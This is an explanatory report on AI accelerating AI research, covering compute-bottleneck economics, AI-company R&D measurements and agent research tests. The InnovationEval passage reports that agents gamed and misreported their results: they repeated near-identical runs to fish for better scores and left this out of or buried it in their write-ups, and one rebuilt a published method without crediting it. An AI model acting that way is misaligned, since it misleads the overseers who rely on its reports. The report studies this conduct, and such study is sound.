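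If each new generation of AI systems needed far fewer observations to learn a task, Davidson's expectation that AI could learn most jobs quickly would be much more plausible. If the number stayed flat while benchmark scores kept rising, the progress would probably be due to better data, and Reed would have good reason to expect AI to need long practice in each new field.

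## How far computing power limits experiments on AI

An AI system has to run some experiments to improve AI, however much it learns from each one, and those experiments need chips. A company that automated its research could soon have the equivalent of millions of extra researchers, but no more chips than before. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

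The objection starts from the fact that researchers can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works. They have to train a model with it, which takes compute. More thinking helps a company use its compute better, for instance by catching a bug before a long run starts, but eventually every run is about as well planned as it can be. After that, adding thinkers won't speed up research. Progress would slow down, because each discovery takes more experiments than the last and the chips can run only a limited number.

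### How much unlimited thinking could add

Economists often use this formula for a process that needs two inputs:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, C is the compute available for experiments, and L is labour, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do. All three equal 1 today. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to compute, and Davidson sets it at 0.5 so that both inputs count equally. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1 − a), so more labour always raises Y, but by less and less. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input puts a ceiling on Y.

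The ceiling appears because a negative power of a huge number is almost zero. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the formula reduces to a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's rate of progress. With ρ = −0.5, it is 0.5^(−2), so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could make progress only four times as fast as today.

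| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

The columns on the right matter because automation could greatly increase labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers once AI reaches expert level, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

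This one parameter also determines whether the estimates of r, the return on research effort, mean what they seem to. An r above 1 was supposed to produce acceleration because better software creates more researchers. But if ρ is negative, more researchers eventually make no difference. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for an explosion with a fixed number of chips:

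- If ρ is above 0, r has to exceed 1.
- If ρ is exactly 0, labour counts only according to its weight. With a = 0.5, r has to exceed 2. (Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 already includes a smaller reduction for fixed compute, so it isn't directly comparable.)
- If ρ is below 0, discoveries would have to get easier so quickly that even a fixed team of human researchers would set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

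Even with a negative ρ, progress could be very fast for a while. With a ceiling of 32, software could improve many times faster than today until the remaining discoveries became too hard to find.

### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Nobody has measured ρ for AI research well, so critics use estimates from other industries. Davidson reports that these range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to about six times. Davidson thinks the figure for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

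One of his reasons is that the borrowed estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by only about a factor of two. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, possibly because firms eventually reorganise to make good use of whichever input is plentiful. A factory might take years to do that, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

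He also describes how abundant thinking could save compute. Researchers could test ideas on smaller models, design more informative experiments, and stop failing runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six, though nobody has seen this situation. If they are right, a ceiling of four is probably too low, because a company could pass it just by bringing everyone up to that level.

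He also argues that C isn't really fixed, because when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The best reply is that researchers may need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Better algorithms make the experiment and the full-sized run more efficient by the same factor, so an experiment that takes 1% of the largest run's compute still takes 1% of it. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore can't run more of these experiments, however good its software becomes.

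Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress hasn't slowed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, considers this a fair point but thinks Davidson overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. At a leading company, such an experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of the best chips, which is probably enough to show whether a method will work at full size. If Josephson is right, companies don't need frontier-sized experiments, but their experiments must still grow with their models.

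Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve in several ways, and a company needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments. Better data or better tools around a finished model might be enough. This is a good reason to doubt that a single limit applies to all AI research, but it doesn't show how much any of these methods could improve AI.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year without more hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects compute to be a strong constraint but still gives about a 15% chance of progress on that scale, so the two disagree less about the most extreme outcome than their arguments suggest. Davidson also expects compute to matter little early on, while labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. However, in the table, 1,000 times the labour makes the pace 32 times today's if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if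 ρ is −0.2, so compute could already matter at the top of that range.

### What four companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed estimates with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can replace thinking, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this response. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises by σ%. It is related to ρ by

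σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

so a σ above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ, and a σ below 1 to a negative ρ and a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they counted all research compute as the input, σ was about 2.6. At that value, compute and thinking would easily replace each other, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

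They then counted near-frontier experiments instead, dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. This reversed the price trend, because although chips became cheaper, the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than researchers' pay. If people could replace such experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards people, but they shifted it towards experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

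The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. We can't tell from the data whether they do, and some of the data are poor. Companies don't publish their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the calculation needs only relative changes. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs under study. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

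Later figures suggest that the ratio is at least very uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that companies use most of their research and development compute before the final run, on experiments, artificial data and models they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's total in 2024. These sources may separate research from training differently, which nobody outside the companies can check.

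The contrast between the two methods remained when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data, when they left out 2024, and when they used only the years since 2020. But a different way of pricing compute reduced the higher estimate from 2.6 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 by less than the margin of error. An estimate of 0.89 would put ρ at about −0.12 and the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace, which would hardly constrain the early stages of an explosion. The near-frontier result is the worrying one for people who expect a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

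### Improvements that pay off only in large runs

Compute may also limit progress after the experiments end. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. A company that stopped enlarging its training runs would gain less from these innovations than past companies did.

The best-studied example is the change from the LSTM, an older design for language networks, to the Transformer. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same result in a run of 10^15 operations. In a run 30 times as large, it needed 26 times less. Another example is Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. It makes almost no difference at 10^20 operations but reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more in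 the largest runs. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary by the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes 91% of the total efficiency gain to scale-dependent innovations.

If these results are right, much of the fast progress in software came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, not from a steady stream of new ideas, as researchers had often thought. This also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past ten years, because measured progress could have stayed fast even if researchers were discovering less.

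Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a company with a fixed amount of compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold as training runs grew, which is about 14 doublings, or one every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have improved only 155-fold, which is about 7 doublings, or one every 13 months. With the same research effort producing half as many doublings, r would fall by half. An estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7, too low for progress to accelerate.

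Even the slower rate depends heavily on luck, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. Without it, the doubling time would be far longer. Small improvements also combine poorly. Judging by their separate effects, a group of later changes to the Transformer should have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.5, but together they reduced it by a factor of only 1.3.

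Not every published estimate of r should be halved, though. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered theirs to account for the lack of bigger machines, so halving their final figure would probably count much the same effect twice.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extended the trend to runs 100,000 times as large. The experiments measured only how well models predict text after pretraining. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning, which the experiments left out, probably also works better at scale, but it finds no conclusive evidence of this.

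The past may also be a poor guide in the other direction, because larger runs may make new kinds of methods possible. A company whose compute stopped growing at a very high level might then still have many of these methods left to find. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could count for or against an explosion.

### Does finding an idea take as much compute as using it?

Josephson argues that the most important advances in AI needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago added several known improvements to a language model with 165 million weights, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates that the Transformer gained a factor of 10 to 50 in large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to advances that depend on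 compute. However, an innovation that helps mainly in large runs may still show promise in a small one.

A commenter on the article's LessWrong forum copy, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, replied that researchers first developed the three largest of these advances at tiny scale. The commenter also pointed out that only one method in the experiment was supposed to depend on compute. That method saves memory when a finished model is running, so it was not meant to improve the score Josephson measured.

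The commenter's main point is convincing for the Transformer. It was six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds. A researcher with very little compute could have seen that it was better, though not how much better it would become. Other ideas are harder to judge from small experiments. According to Epoch AI, a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 found that many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with one as weak as GPT-2.

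DeepSeek's experience also supports both sides. Export controls limited the Chinese company's access to the best chips. The final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Clever engineering replaced a lot of compute. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale, and the comparison leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.

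### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimates inconclusive, but warn that such trials would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

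The survey might not help much, because no manager could judge precisely enough to tell the possible values of ρ apart. With equal weights in the formula, doubling only the number of researchers would make progress 41% faster if ρ is 0, 40% faster if it is −0.2, and 37% faster if it is −0.5. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 10, 6 or 3.3 times as fast as today, and those differences would be much easier to detect. A company can't hire that many researchers for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents. The test would still have to separate the effects of scarce compute from those of agents repeating one another's work.

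Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents would spend a fixed period trying to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The results would show when additional agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. If researchers also varied the number of chips, they could see whether the larger groups were short of compute or separate tasks. Results from a small model wouldn't show whether the discoveries carry over to the largest training runs, so Epoch AI also wants researchers to repeat the scale experiments with far more compute.

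Cunningham and colleagues make their own rough forecast without the formula. To judge whether AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration, they need to know only how much a slightly better model speeds up research today. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and the effect seems to be growing. But if ρ is negative, the effect could shrink again as thinking becomes plentiful and chips stay scarce, so passing 15% wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasts.

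A slowdown in the supply of chips would provide another test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which compute determines the pace of progress. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown at a steady rate, and in the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves that rate too. If compute growth actually slowed and task length kept growing as fast as before, compute would matter less than the model assumes. To interpret the result, researchers would need to know how much compute companies use for experiments as well as for training.

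## What AI companies measure in their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is already done by AI. The figures describe real work that outsiders rarely see, but each company chose what to measure and what to release.

### Code

Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It may be slightly low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

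In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable, but they didn't save four years of work, because Anthropic would never have given a person that job.

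Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold increase in code implies about researchers' speed. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase must mean that the other work has also become faster, or that engineers now write more code that needs little of it. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one participant favoured the second explanation because a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

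Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. In a retrospective test, automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service. One employee described days when everything breaks, adding, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." If people don't understand the code they are responsible for, repairs may later take up some of the time saved in writing it.

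### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same research exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

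The size of this 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world speed-up, and can't use it to train its next model 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful because they all did the same exercise. It shows very rapid improvement at a kind of work that researchers really do, but under ideal conditions, where someone else has chosen the goal and the model can measure its success quickly and exactly.

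Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course, showed various models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Proposals from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance with 129 cases.

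Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so these results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's decision was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% against poor decisions and 20% against strong ones, Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The judge was also a Claude model, and might rate proposals that resemble its own more highly. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than deciding which investigation to start, and Anthropic still regards the latter as a human strength.

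Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without that strength, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but the speedup depends on how much time people need to direct the work and check the results.

A later estimate covers more of the research process. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies track how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. We can't convert this share directly into a speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if work that used to fill 26% of researchers' time took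 no time, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude may be leading work that nobody would have done without it.

### Agents at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. Several agents often run at once, and the total includes agents started by other agents. The figure measures running time, not results, so an agent that runs for three hours and fails adds more to it than one that succeeds in ten minutes.

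The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025. This is closer to a measure of research, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents.

Agents have probably removed some delays. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined, and apparently did not move to another channel staffed by people. But high-level planning remained a tiny part of agents' output.

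OpenAI also tries to estimate how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from the company's November report:

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. If researchers learned to keep the hardest tasks for themselves, agents would succeed more often without having improved. If researchers began giving agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the agents' improvement.

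Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Research projects usually combine many tasks. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, agents would complete the project without help only about 2% of the time. Agents can still save a lot of time if a person corrects their failures. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

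### Why activity and progress differ

OpenAI describes research as a series of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs, and add successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. Anthropic has seen bottlenecks outside code review as well, because its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

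Chips are another limit, and an unplanned event at OpenAI gives some evidence of how scarce they are. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by using the chips for other models. They evidently had plenty of other uses for the compute, which fits the argument that compute limits research, though it doesn't show how useful those other experiments were.

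OpenAI surveyed researchers for the November report, asking what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. We can make a rough estimate of the speed-up from these answers using the economists' formula for compute and labour, with equal weights and ρ at 0. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about compute implies that each person is about 1.4 times as productive. Because labour is only one of the two inputs, the whole team would work about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

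Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic report, among other things, and added that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. OpenAI's question avoids asking for a multiple, but researchers may have imagined going back to weaker agents instead of none, and nobody actually had to give up any colleagues or chips.

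### How much faster is progress overall?

The best outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

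The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would make later growth look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos followed by ordinary progress, while the unreleased models show continued acceleration.

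METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would be responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

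In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers very roughly 10 times. If better software and more training compute each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If labour and compute for experiments count equally and ρ is 0, labour then has to speed up 9 times (3²). Cotra's estimate also allows for some uncertainty in these steps and for ideas getting harder to find.

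The answer changes a great deal if compute is a tighter limit. The table applies the same reasoning to other values of ρ and to the range of METR's estimates:

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up if ρ = 0 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 42 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 48 | Impossible |

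Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models. If both this figure and METR's central estimate are right, ρ is probably close to −0.2 or above, so compute hasn't yet prevented a large acceleration. A value of −0.5 would require researchers to work 42 times as fast, and nobody reports a speed-up that large. But the trade-offs OpenAI's researchers said they would accept fit the first row much better. The two companies may differ, but a gap this wide suggests that at least one group is misjudging how much AI helps.

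Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind this finding too.

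### Which view the figures favour

The measurements give the most support to the view that self-improvement can start inside a data centre. Davidson and Houlden's results depend mainly on their guess that software progress would become about eight times as fast once AI replaced human researchers. That guess looks reasonable, and perhaps low, if software progress is already three times as fast at a company where people still lead most of the work, but it looks much less well supported if the true overall speed-up is 1.1 times. Even a doubling in speed wouldn't show that r is above 1, because progress could slow again as the easier improvements run out.

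The evidence also doesn't refute Reed's argument that the outside world will set the pace. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Reed expects scores to rise faster than ability in the wider world. The agents' success in watching training runs and fixing failed experiments is only weak evidence against Reed, who accepts that an AI company can get real feedback on its own programming. Agents did less well on other work and play only a small part in planning, which suggests that progress is uneven even inside the companies.

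The companies' research provides the least evidence about Silver and Sutton's view that AI will learn mainly from its own experience. In the speed exercise, Claude acts, measures the result and tries again, so feedback clearly helps it. But its weights don't change, and neither company has reported how much an agent improves at a job after weeks of doing it. Companies have made rapid gains since 2025 without the continual learning that Silver and Sutton want, so they can evidently still make considerable progress without it.

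### What companies could disclose

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish regular indicators of self-improvement, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. Two simple additions would be among the most useful. OpenAI could give each new model the same research tasks, so that changes in what people delegate wouldn't affect the results. Anthropic could repeat its judgement test on randomly chosen decisions, with human judges for some of them.

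To find out whether compute limits progress, outsiders would need to know how much compute each company uses for experiments, separate from its final training runs, and how many experiments it runs and their typical size. The companies could also report how long a successful idea takes to reach an AI model that helps with research, which is the delay that limits growth in Burtsev's model. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information that could help competitors. Much of that information would probably lose its commercial value with time, so the company could publish it later.

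Measuring the speed-up directly would require an experiment on the researchers themselves. A company could withdraw coding agents from randomly chosen teams for a month, then ask people who don't know which teams kept the agents to judge the results. This would be expensive, and a month is too short to show the effect on large projects. But it would show whether a team without agents loses a fifth of its progress, as OpenAI's survey implies, or most of it, as the reports from Anthropic's staff suggest.

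## Tests that give AI systems a whole research project

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures mostly describe tasks within projects that people lead. In other tests, an agent is given the entire project. It gets a goal, some chips and a time limit, and has to find an idea, try it out and report what happened. The results range from almost complete success to almost complete failure, depending on what the agents had to beat and how easily they could check their progress.

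### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can match a recent human discovery that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a late-stage training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared each agent's gain with SDPO's.

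Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%, and Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier work it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than these. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method leaves a model's average score at 60, and chance typically moves each run by about one point, the best of 10 runs will average about 61.5 and the best of 100 about 62.5. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up,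 and Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

Epoch AI also tested models that had access to the answer. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the SDPO paper. The model got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but didn't mention SDPO in its report. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of them matched the original result, so the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

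This evidence comes from one paper and a small number of runs. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded, and most human projects produce nothing as useful. A fairer comparison would give the same chips to researchers who hadn't read the paper and see how often they matched it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

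### Where agents beat researchers

An Anthropic study from April 2026 had a very different outcome. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, having learned from the teacher's often mistaken answers. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

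PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, and their computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days would have put in a little over 100. The comparison is therefore uneven, but an agent cost only $22 an hour, and a company could easily pay for more of them.

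The methods were real ideas that people could understand. One estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, using the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student agreed. It then corrected the answers and trained the student on them. But the methods didn't always work in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new subjects, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made performance in programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-estimating method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their adaptation of the method was partly to blame.

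In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each trial involved training a small model, with roughly two to seven billion weights, for about half an hour on one chip.

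The agents' score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator measured the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that training closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which favors methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would score 42.5% with an ordinary average but only 20% with a geometric mean. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that there was an additional, hidden benchmark. On that benchmark, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

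For comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote down 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't consider this a direct contest, because the agents could learn from each result and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 trials, so it includes some luck. In a second comparison, which avoids much of this unfairness, thirty runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to start on problems like these.

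### What a ready-made score changes

The August agents succeeded with about a fortieth of the computing power that each InnovationEval agent had, since 150 trials at half an hour each take about 75 GPU-hours. But they had an easier standard to beat, because an untested idea is usually worth less than a published innovation. They could also learn from every trial within about an hour, whereas a new reinforcement learning method probably takes longer to test.

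If an agent quickly gets a reliable score for each attempt, it can make up for poor judgement by trying many things. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts might replace research taste. But it says it chose weak-to-strong training because the problem has a single, objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests what happens without such a measure. It had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. It compared each model with the best of at least two human experts per task. If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. On these tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

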